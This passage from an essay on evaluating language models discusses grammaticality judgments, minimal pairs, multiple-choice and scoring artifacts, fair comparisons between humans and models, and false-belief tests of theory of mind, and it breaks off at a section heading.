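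The bias towards yes explains only part of this. Davinci3 answered yes to 95% of the good sentences and 83% of the bad ones, so it barely told them apart. Signal detection theory has a standard correction that separates sensitivity from a preference for one answer, and it gives a score of only about 63% for an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-tested the two GPT-3 models by direct measurement. For each sentence they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. Linguists call this a minimal pair. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all of the pairs, except on centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The size of the preference also predicted people's answers. The less surprising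 a model found a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. (Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so a negative correlation here means agreement.)

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the participants accepted it.

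Finally, they noticed that people had pressed one of two keys while the models had answered freely, so they gave the models the same instructions as people, to reply C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, while the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants. Letting the models answer freely had therefore caused much of davinci3's bias, but it didn't explain why davinci3 scored near chance when asked and near the maximum when measured directly.

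Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the re-test had replaced the original task with a different one. People can judge a sentence without seeing another version of it. They argued that if probability is informative about grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the good sentences from the bad. The best cut-off they found in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same accuracy as asking the models.

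They also found that one of the replies coded as correct was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which merely ends in the right letter. This is a fair criticism of the new prompts, but it doesn't affect the probabilities.

### What each side means by competence

Dentella and colleagues hold that someone who has learned a rule applies it consistently and reliably recognises violations of it, so accurate, stable judgments of single sentences are part of knowing the grammar. Hu and her co-authors take competence to be the generalisations that lead a speaker or model to favour well-formed sentences, and they treat the ability to report on those generalisations as a separate skill. A later paper, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would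 have the same knowledge of sentence structure as any other model but could not answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the reply that the models they tested had misunderstood the task. They pointed out that ChatGPT issues a warning when it cannot complete a request, and that no warnings appeared. This is weak evidence, because a model can carry out the wrong task without any sign of it, as less capable models did on the n-back memory test. Their better argument is that if researchers can always blame the test when a model fails, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

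GPT-4's success with the original question partly answers this, since it shows that a model can pass the test people took, though the sentences were already public and may have been in its training data. The critics are right that davinci3 did not judge sentences as people do, and its probabilities cannot change that, but whether it had learned the grammar is a separate question. Millière, who reviewed the evidence, thinks the results from minimal pairs strongly qualify the original negative finding.

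### Can probability stand for grammaticality?

The probability of a sentence also depends on its length, how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is. Hu and colleagues responded to the argument about cut-offs with a simple theory of how these influences combine. A writer has a message *m* in mind and usually expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) but sometimes makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence adds up all the ways it could have come about:

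P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Suppose that errors are rare, with probability ε, and that each grammatical sentence expresses one message. For a minimal pair with the same message, the sum then reduces to

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

where A reflects how easily this particular error arises. The message affects both sentences equally, so it cancels out when a researcher compares them.

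The probability of the message does not cancel across different pairs. Suppose ε × A is one in a thousand. If a common message has a probability of one in a million, its ungrammatical version has a probability of one in a billion. If a rare message has a probability of one in ten billion, even its grammatical version is less probable than the ungrammatical version of the common one. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. For example, GPT-2, an early model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

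Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, separation was poor. They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation. That was the ceiling even for scores that correct for length and word frequency, such as

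score = [log P(sentence) − Σ log P(each token on its own)] / number of tokens

The failed cut-off is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammar, because even a model that had learned the grammar perfectly could fail in the same way.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, extended the argument by varying what was wrong with a sentence. They started from 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd but possible) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). If low probability indicated bad grammar, "water cold" should have had the lowest probability. All eight models gave the nonsensical endings a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones. Seven gave the odd endings about the same probability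 as the ungrammatical ones, and the eighth gave the odd endings a lower probability.

This is good evidence that a sentence's low probability does not show that it is ungrammatical. It is a much weaker objection to minimal pairs, in which the researcher already knows how the sentences differ and tests only whether the model responds to that difference. The models did respond to "water cold". The result is also consistent with the theory of messages and errors, because hardly anyone has reason to write about a glass of laptops.

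A comparison of probabilities can mislead more seriously if the two sentences differ in something else the model can use. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models give impossible events a lower probability than merely unlikely ones. Earlier results had suggested that they do. But when the impossible ending was related to the rest of the sentence, the models could do worse than chance. They gave a higher probability to the impossible "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence with the merely unlikely ending "explorer". If a test's impossible endings were all unrelated to their contexts, a model that only tracks which words go together would pass, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it can tell impossible events from unlikely ones.

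A high average can mislead as well. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of English grammar, consists of 67 sets of minimal pairs, each on a different construction. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* that Llama-3-70B scored 84% overall but about 50%, no better than guessing, on two of these constructions. The overall score would support the claim that the model has learned much of English grammar, but not that it has learned any particular rule.

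Researchers can also evaluate models without using probabilities. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, studied the lists of numbers that 25 models use to represent sentences internally. They averaged these numbers separately over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then classified new sentences, one at a time, by their position along this direction. This worked on 13% of the BLiMP sets in the smallest model and 94% in the best.

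To check that the direction wasn't just tracking probability, the researchers computed it again from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the method relied on probability, accuracy should have dropped to chance, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 percentage points. The direction also picked up some other properties, such as plausibility, though much less often than grammar.

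These results count against the view that models have only likelihood to rely on. They also partly meet the critics' demand for a test of single sentences. However, the researchers supplied the labels that defined the direction, so the method shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it when it writes or answers a question.

### When the options give the answer away

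Multiple choice lowers demands in a different way, by letting the model recognise the answer instead of finding it, but the options can contain clues unrelated to the capacity under test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. *TS-Skill* (2026) points out that in a test on charts of measurements over time, the options can reveal the unit, likely range or format of the answer, which lets a model rule out some options without analysing the data.

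*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) shows how this happens in calculations. Models answered the same problems in two formats, either by choosing from a list of options or, without options, by writing a program whose result had to be within 5% of the correct value. On problems where the program's result was far off, a model given options often reached the same wrong value and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, its response included a remark that the result was not among the options. These answers were still scored as correct.

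The same study found errors in the answer keys of 19 of its 67 problem templates. Removing these templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from options. Multiple choice had partly concealed the faulty keys, because a model can select the option marked as correct even if the problem doesn't lead to it.

Current models differ in how much answer options help them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about the news, with five options and with none. Options raised scores by about 11% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. If these are percentage points, blind guessing alone cannot explain the larger gap, because it adds at most 20 points, and only for a model that knows none of the answers. GPT-4o-mini was probably eliminating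 some of the options. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the score without options is a better guide to how accurate its answers to them will be.

The format can also change which model looks best. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends hiding the options, letting the model answer freely, and having a second model check the answer against a reference. Several models' rankings changed significantly under this method, which also agreed better with human graders. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that accuracy and sensitivity to option order can diverge, so a good multiple-choice score does not guarantee consistent choices.

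### The scoring rule can choose the answer

Forced choice by probability has a further problem, which Tsvilodub and colleagues raised in 2024. The result can depend on how the researcher combines the probabilities of an option's tokens. Take the coat that seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50, with invented probabilities for each token:

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Average per token (geometric mean) |
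|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| $1.50 | 0.5, 0.15, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.48 |

The model prefers the tempting answer when answers are scored by the product, but the correct answer when they are scored by the average. Hu and Frank used the product for their digit grids and the average for problems like this one. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it also rewards an answer whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, as "50" is after "$1.". A researcher who tries both rules and reports only the better result could wrongly conclude that the model is capable of reflection.

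Many evaluations avoid long options by comparing only the probabilities of the labels, such as "A" and "B", as the first token of the reply. But the most probable first token may be a word such as "The", and the reply that follows may argue for an option whose label was less probable. Hu and Frank cite several studies in which production and forced choice disagreed. The label probabilities may be the only usable evidence for a base model that cannot keep to the format, but for a chatbot that answers in full sentences, they can favor an option that users would never see it choose.

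### When choosing is harder than writing

Forced choice isn't always the easier method. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2024) found that models did better at generating answers than at choosing among them, across a range of models and tasks. Hu and Frank suggest this was because the wrong options included "hard negatives", which are designed to be easily mistaken for the right answer.

The answer options can determine whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right. A model with only vague knowledge of Australian geography could pick Canberra as the capital from a list with Paris, Lima and Tokyo, but might fail if the alternatives were Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. It might also write "Canberra" when given no options, because that is the most common continuation, but choose Sydney when it appears in a list. Hu and Frank relate the choice of options to the researcher's purpose.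 Someone looking for the first signs of a capacity will choose different alternatives from someone testing its limits.

The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies only the wrong options. Many of the models that Sieker and Zarrieß tested were better at judging than at writing, the opposite of what West and colleagues found. Sieker and Zarrieß also found that a model's correct judgment on an item did not reliably predict that it would produce an appropriate answer to the same item. Forced choice and production may therefore test partly different abilities, in which case neither is simply a less demanding version of the other.

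### Purer or only easier

Researchers can check whether a lower-demand method is purer by applying it to a system that lacks the target capacity. If the method only removes an obstacle, that system should still score at chance, and only systems with the capacity should gain. If the system without the capacity also gains, the method has made the test easier to pass without it. On a sound multiple-choice test, for example, a model that sees the options but not the question should not beat chance. For grammar, the check could be a program that only counts which words occur side by side. If that program gets a sentence pair right, a model's success on the same pair is weak evidence that the model has learned a grammatical rule.

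Whether a method with fewer demands misleads also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that davinci3 had picked up a contrast in English grammar, well-matched minimal pairs are a purer test than a question, because they do not require the model to know what "grammatically correct" means. But they are too easy as a test of whether it could proofread a letter, because they show the corrected sentence next to the faulty one, and a proofreader has only the letter.

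## How can people and models be tested on equal terms?

In the dispute over grammar judgments, most models lost their bias towards "yes" once they received the same instructions as people. A gap between people and models can therefore come from differences in test conditions as well as differences in knowledge.

### A chimpanzee, a crossword puzzle and fair comparison

Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak English, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recounts how researchers removed this obstacle by teaching American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but far fewer than a child with the same experience, and never acquired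 the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language than their failure to speak.

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the practical limits that stop each creature from showing what it knows. This sometimes requires using different materials for each group. To study how animals and people learn from rewards, researchers give rodents water or cocaine, children stickers and adults money. Giving every group money would make the comparison worthless, because money doesn't reward a rodent.

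Firestone wants researchers to hold comparisons with machines to the same standard. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image-recognition programs that confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. One program, for example, labels a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle. A person would probably describe the bars, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone therefore had people choose between the program's label and one or more labels drawn at random, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the program's label more often than chance.

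The answer format was therefore part of why the program's answers looked so strange. It is harder to say how large a part it played, because people chose among a few labels and the program chose among about a thousand. A person who sees a faint resemblance to a crossword can rule out "bagel", but might not be able to rule out "chainlink fence".

Machines sometimes still fail under fairer conditions. Firestone also describes nine image networks trained to judge relations between abstract shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched and whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone takes this as a real difference between people and those networks, much like Nim's failure to learn grammar.

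### Three added words

A dispute about grammar shows how much test conditions can matter for language models. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can keep track of two subjects at once. In "The keys that the man holds are", one clause sits inside another, so "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". A longer version, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", puts three more words between "man" and "holds". Many linguists consider recursion, the ability to build one structure inside another, a hallmark of human language.

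Lakretz and colleagues used direct measurement, comparing the probabilities that models gave to the singular and plural forms of each verb. The English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. In the short sentences, the models nearly always gave the correct form of the inner verb the higher probability. In the long ones, every model fell below chance in at least one condition. The GPT-2 models failed when a singular subject stood between two plural nouns. In sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets...", they gave the plural verb ("hold") a higher probability than the singular ("holds") more than half the time.

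Distance alone can't explain this, because the GPT-2 models did better than chance on the outer verb, which is even further from its subject. Millière notes that the much larger GPT-3 had this problem too, failing to beat chance in the same condition.

The human results came from an earlier experiment, in which 61 Italian students read sentences one word at a time, two per second, and reported errors. They also found the inner verb harder than the outer one. They beat chance even on the hardest sentences, though only slightly, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

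The students received much more help than the models. They knew they were looking for errors, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and found out after every answer whether it was right. The models received only the beginning of a sentence. The scoring also differed, because only the students could be biased towards accepting sentences. The students also read Italian, while the main results for the models were in English.

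Lampinen pointed out that people and models had not received the same help, and ran the test on two versions of the Chinchilla model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt included either two or eight example sentences, and the two-example version contained less information than the instructions people had received. Lappin (2026) reports the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences, while the larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples.

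Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure, even after their training. The original comparison had therefore set unprepared models against people who were still improving during the test. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human competence. An example would be assuming that people handle such sentences easily because recursion is a hallmark of human language.

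### Did the examples teach the grammar?

The examples may have taught Chinchilla the pattern, in which case its score reflects what it can learn from a prompt rather than what it already knew. But 40 practice sentences and constant feedback may also have taught the students, so anyone who discounts Chinchilla's score for this reason should discount the students' scores too.

A prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so Chinchilla could already do whatever it did with the examples. The critic's objection still stands, because that could include learning a new pattern from the prompt. But two sentences are very little to learn agreement from. If both examples had a plural outer subject and a singular inner one, they would fit the rule "make the inner verb singular and the outer verb plural" as well as they fit the real rule. A model that relied on the wrong rule would fail once the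 test changed which nouns were plural. The smaller model's success with two examples therefore more likely reflects something it had learned in training.

The models' success on new structures also counts against the idea that the examples taught them the skill being tested. Millière and Rathkopf note that models given examples did well even on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on. If the examples were less deeply nested than the test sentences, the models could not have succeeded just by copying the examples' pattern.

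The gain from two examples to eight is harder to interpret, because the additional sentences could have taught the model something or made it clearer what kind of text to continue. Researchers could find out which by replacing the nested examples with simple sentences such as "The man holds the keys." These would show that the text is made of complete, grammatical sentences but would not demonstrate nested agreement. If they raised the score as much as nested examples did, teaching would be an unlikely explanation. If only nested examples helped, the critic would have a stronger case.

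It is also unclear what obstacle the examples removed. The models in the original test had no question to misunderstand, since the researchers only compared probabilities. Because writers occasionally slip, a model that predicts ordinary text should give the wrong verb some probability, but not more than the right one. GPT-2 did have trouble finding the subject in these sentences. The best reading of both experiments is that Chinchilla could handle nested agreement with a little context, and that other models' failures without context are poor evidence of a fundamental limit.

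### Thirteen tasks from the psychology laboratory

Researchers can reduce the problem of unequal help by comparing patterns of difficulty instead of overall scores. Help that benefits every type of sentence equally doesn't change how the types rank in difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven difficult structures by how well people and models handled them, and found that larger models generally had rankings closer to people's. Models differed from people mainly in having particular trouble with garden-path sentences, which initially mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell."

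But people and models can find the same condition harder and still make very different errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, using human data from earlier studies. The tasks cover memory, attention, confidence and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The table gives some of the average results.

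| Task | People | Models | What changed for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct | Digits stay visible, no timing |
| Repeat three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct | Digits stay visible, no timing |
| Report whether a letter matches the one two places back | 7.1% false alarms on ordinary letters | 32.8% | Earlier letters stay visible, no timing |
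| Name a colour when the word agrees with it | 97.6% correct | 92.6% correct | A written label replaces coloured ink, no timing |
| Name a colour when the word conflicts with it | 92.5% correct | 55.5% correct | A written label replaces coloured ink, no timing |
| Recall a list of 16 words, first attempt | 7.2 words | 13.5 words | List stays visible |

In the Stroop colour-naming task, a conflicting word lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points for people and 37 for models. In the letter task, both groups reported more false matches for lures, which are letters chosen to be easily mistaken for a match, than for ordinary letters. A researcher who looked only at this difference would have called the models humanlike and missed how often they reported false matches for ordinary letters.

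Some of these models may not have understood the tasks. Hou and colleagues scored all 54, but also repeated the comparison with only the models that met a minimum standard on each task. For Stroop, a model had to beat chance when the word and the colour agreed. This is a weak test of understanding, as they acknowledge, because a model that reads the word instead of naming the colour will pass. The standard for the letter task was also low. Of the 32 models that met it, only three reached 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally, and all three reason at length before answering.

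Even these weak standards changed some results. In one memory task, people who have studied a list of related words often "recognise" a related word that wasn't on it. Models seemed much less prone to this than people, but most of the difference disappeared among the 21 models that could tell studied words from new ones. In a task that asks which way a central arrow points, the difference grew instead. Across all 54 models, conflicting arrows on either side raised errors by about 6 points more than they did in people. Among the 18 models that could do the task when the arrows agreed, the gap was 32 points. A model that fails the easy trials has little accuracy left to lose on the hard ones, so including such models can hide the effect of the conflict.

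An auxiliary demand also affected how models bet in a task about artificial grammars. After each answer, they had to bet one or two sweets on being right. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, which always bet low despite getting 86.7% of the answers right. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models in this rerun, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time whichever bet it stood for, so their bets mostly reflected a preference for a label rather than confidence in their answers.

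Models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's ratings did, with an AUC of 0.57 compared with 0.71. Token probabilities did better, reaching 0.76 in the 41 models that gave enough usable data. The probabilities contained information that the ratings mostly missed, much as Hu and Levy had found for grammar. But researchers can't read such probabilities from people, so comparing the models' 0.76 with people's 0.71 means comparing a direct measurement with a self-report.

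Hou and colleagues also tested whether names such as "working memory" describe anything in the models. If they did, a model's scores on some of the tasks that psychologists group under one name should help predict its scores on the others. The psychologists' groups did not predict scores reliably better than random groups, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes predicted at least as well. Larger models generally scored higher across the tasks but were not consistently closer to people.

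No people took the text versions, so any of these differences could come partly from the conversion to text.

### The same words, different work

Identical instructions can set people and models different tasks. People who try to recall a list of 16 words have to remember them, so their scores measure learning, and in the human data they gained about 1.5 words with each further attempt. The list was still in the models' context, so their scores mainly measure copying. They recalled most of the words on the first attempt and did not improve.

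Some steps remain hard for a model even when the material is in view. Models reversed three visible digits correctly only 61% of the time, whereas a person who could see the digits would hardly ever fail. Counting along a scrambled alphabet was also harder for models than it would be for a person with the alphabet in view.

Having to ignore something can be another hidden demand. Lappin describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. Earlier experiments had found that a preceding text pulls people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Pictures had little or no such effect on people, but they did on the models. People seem able to ignore the picture, whereas a model processes it as part of the context for the sentence.

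### Which kind of equality?

"Equal terms" can mean giving people and models the same materials. This shows how each performs on the test in that form, which may be enough for an employer who would give the same materials to either. But as the word lists illustrate, it doesn't show why one did better.

Equal terms can also mean giving people and models the same help, including instructions, examples and feedback. Lampinen's experiment came closer to this than the original comparison, and it supports the claim that Chinchilla, with a little preparation, handles nested agreement at least as well as the students did. Exact equality is hard to define because nobody knows how many practice sentences for a student are equivalent to two examples for a model.

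Researchers can instead try to get the best performance from each side, as Nim's teachers did by using signs. This is the right comparison for claims about what people and models can do, and a failure under these conditions is the strongest evidence that a capacity is missing. But researchers must make as much effort for people as for models. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't go back, while Chinchilla could draw on the whole sentence when it predicted the verb. With the sentence on paper and plenty of time, the students would probably have made far fewer errors. Chinchilla's higher score therefore doesn't show that it knows the grammar better than they do.

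## What does a false-belief test measure in a language model?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and to use these to predict or explain what they do. Its best-known test is a short story. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the chocolate.

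The test needs a false belief because, if Anne had left the chocolate alone, a child could predict where Sally would look from knowing only where the chocolate is. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly and younger children tend to fail, so many psychologists concluded that children start to understand beliefs at about four. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argued that the test doesn't support this conclusion.

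Their first reason is that passing takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally couldn't see the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. With simpler questions or memory aids, 3-year-olds often pass. They fail similar tasks that don't involve beliefs, such as one where somebody photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. A 3-year-old's failure on the Sally task may therefore not reflect a specific difficulty with beliefs. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the Sally task, which is better evidence of such a difficulty.

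The second reason is that theory of mind includes much more than passing this test. In one experiment, 2-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf. When they asked a parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. They seem to have considered what the parent knew, although children of that age fail the Sally task. Psychologists still disagree about whether the test's other demands hide an early understanding of belief. Moll (2023) defends a third view, that the understanding develops in steps.

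Bloom and German thought that passing a false-belief test was more informative than failing it, and that it would be big news if a 2-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. We can't assume that passing is as informative for a language model, which may have been trained on many versions of the test's story.

### What a wrong answer shows

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of the story from an earlier study, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 forms each. The main character either sees the object move or misses it. The last sentence mentions either a belief ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or an action ("John goes to get the wine from the..."). The forms also balance which location is mentioned first and last, so a model can't do well by always repeating the most recent one.

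The researchers used direct measurement, comparing the probabilities the models gave to each of the two locations as the next word. They also searched the training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and found none of the scenarios there. People had answered 83% of the false-belief versions correctly, about the same as the 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds who passed the original test in the 1980s.

The table gives the share of stories in which OLMo 2 base models predicted the object's old location. A model that tracks beliefs should predict the old location when the character missed the move, but not when the character saw it. Larger models did better when the character had a false belief but worse when the belief was true, so accuracy on false beliefs alone can mislead.

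| Parameters | Last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |
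| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

The 13-billion-parameter model's 94% score on false-belief stories ending in "thinks" mostly reflects a tendency to choose the old location after that word. The model also predicted the old location in 81% of the stories in which the character had watched the move. If a researcher gave it only the false-belief stories, it would seem to outperform people. With "goes to get", its false-belief score is only 54%, close to chance, but it distinguishes much better between characters who saw the move and those who didn't. The "goes to get" results are therefore stronger evidence that the model responds to what the character knows.

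"Thinks" plausibly has this effect because a writer who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, and might say "thinks" if Alex were wrong. The word is therefore a cue that the belief is false. In Messick's terms, it adds irrelevant easiness to the false-belief stories and irrelevant difficulty to the others.

People also respond to the hint in the word "thinks". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and Jones, 2026) compared people with 41 open-weight models and found that the word's effect on people was within the range of its effects on models. People were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew. Older children also do badly on true-belief versions of the test, and *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) investigated whether this is partly because of how they interpret the question.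 An error on a true-belief story is therefore not enough to show that a child or a model can't track beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the effect of "thinks" by changing a model's activations. They took pairs of stories that differed only in whether the ending said "thinks" and calculated the average difference in activations between the two endings. They then added this difference to the model's activations as it processed stories without "thinks". The model got more false-belief stories right and more true-belief stories wrong, as if the word had been there. They conclude that the word can interfere with reasoning about beliefs, not that the model lacks such reasoning.

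A model can also fail because it has lost track of the story. Psychologists check for this in children by asking control questions. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, similarly asked models where the object was at the end and who had moved it. During training, models generally learned to answer these questions before they passed the false-belief test, and they answered them more accurately than the false-belief questions. But even OLMo 2 13B didn't fully distinguish between the characters. When the story ended with the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the model's predictions still depended on what the other character knew.

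### A failure that a prompt can remove

Some models fail a harder version of the test even though they can handle each of its parts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used items in which Ben believes a cup is blue, while Anna knows it is red. The model had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is ___", which is a second-order question because it asks about a belief about a belief. Both colours appear and their order varies, so copying a colour or choosing the last one doesn't help.

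Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B usually gave the cup's real colour and was right only 9% of the time, whereas guessing at random between the two colours would give 50%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 94%.

A few worked examples hardly helped the base model. But when the prompt spelled out the steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter base models scored 99% and 100%. Steele and colleagues call this prompt a scaffold. They describe the original failure as a "display boundary", a limit on what the models show when asked plainly, rather than proof that the models lack the underlying computation.

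The result rules out the simplest interpretation of the 9%, that the base model can't represent Ben's belief separately from reality. It is less clear that the model had the full second-order capacity. Breaking "Anna thinks Ben thinks" into two steps may be part of what the question was meant to test, just as finding the relation between two letters may be part of analogy. Steele and colleagues present the finding as preliminary.

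Their results for a smaller model show that help can also produce a false success. In one test, a character saw one person paint a cup but did not see another person paint it, and the 3-billion-parameter base model had to say what colour the character thought the cup was. Four examples raised its accuracy to 87%, regardless of the order of events, so they seem to have revealed an ability. In another test, the text stated both what a character believed and what was true. Four examples there taught the same model what seems to be a shortcut, a strategy that depended on which statement came first.

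### What a right answer shows

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests at the level of 9-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories that caused models to fail. One change made a container transparent, so that a character could see its contents regardless of the label. A model that had worked out the character's belief should have changed its answer. The failures suggested that the models had instead learned what usually happens in such stories.

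Newer models are harder to mislead. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of these alterations, because the originals might have been in the training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all reason at length before answering, and also tested Claude with reasoning turned off. On ten stories covering five of the alterations, the reasoning models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10, while Claude without reasoning scored 7.

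Nearly every model failed the other two alterations. One used transparent containers, and only GPT-5 got any credit, earning half marks. The other put an object on top of something instead of inside it. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when coming back into the room. In its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task, and it answered that Adu would look on the chest.

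De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is only obvious to someone who can picture the room. But Claude's remark is also consistent with it recognising a familiar plot and giving the usual answer. Adding a sentence saying that Adu can see the top of the suitcase would help separate the two explanations. If Claude still chose the chest, difficulty picturing the room would be an unlikely reason. The researchers also gave these stories only to models, so we can't be certain that people would find them all easy.

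Other evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. The researchers conclude that long reasoning can be harmful in social tasks. However, they limited most models to 2,048 tokens of output, and DeepSeek R1's errors on the hardest benchmark clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where the limit would cut off an answer at four or five characters per token. Some of these errors may therefore reflect the output limit rather than difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

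### Looking inside a model that passes

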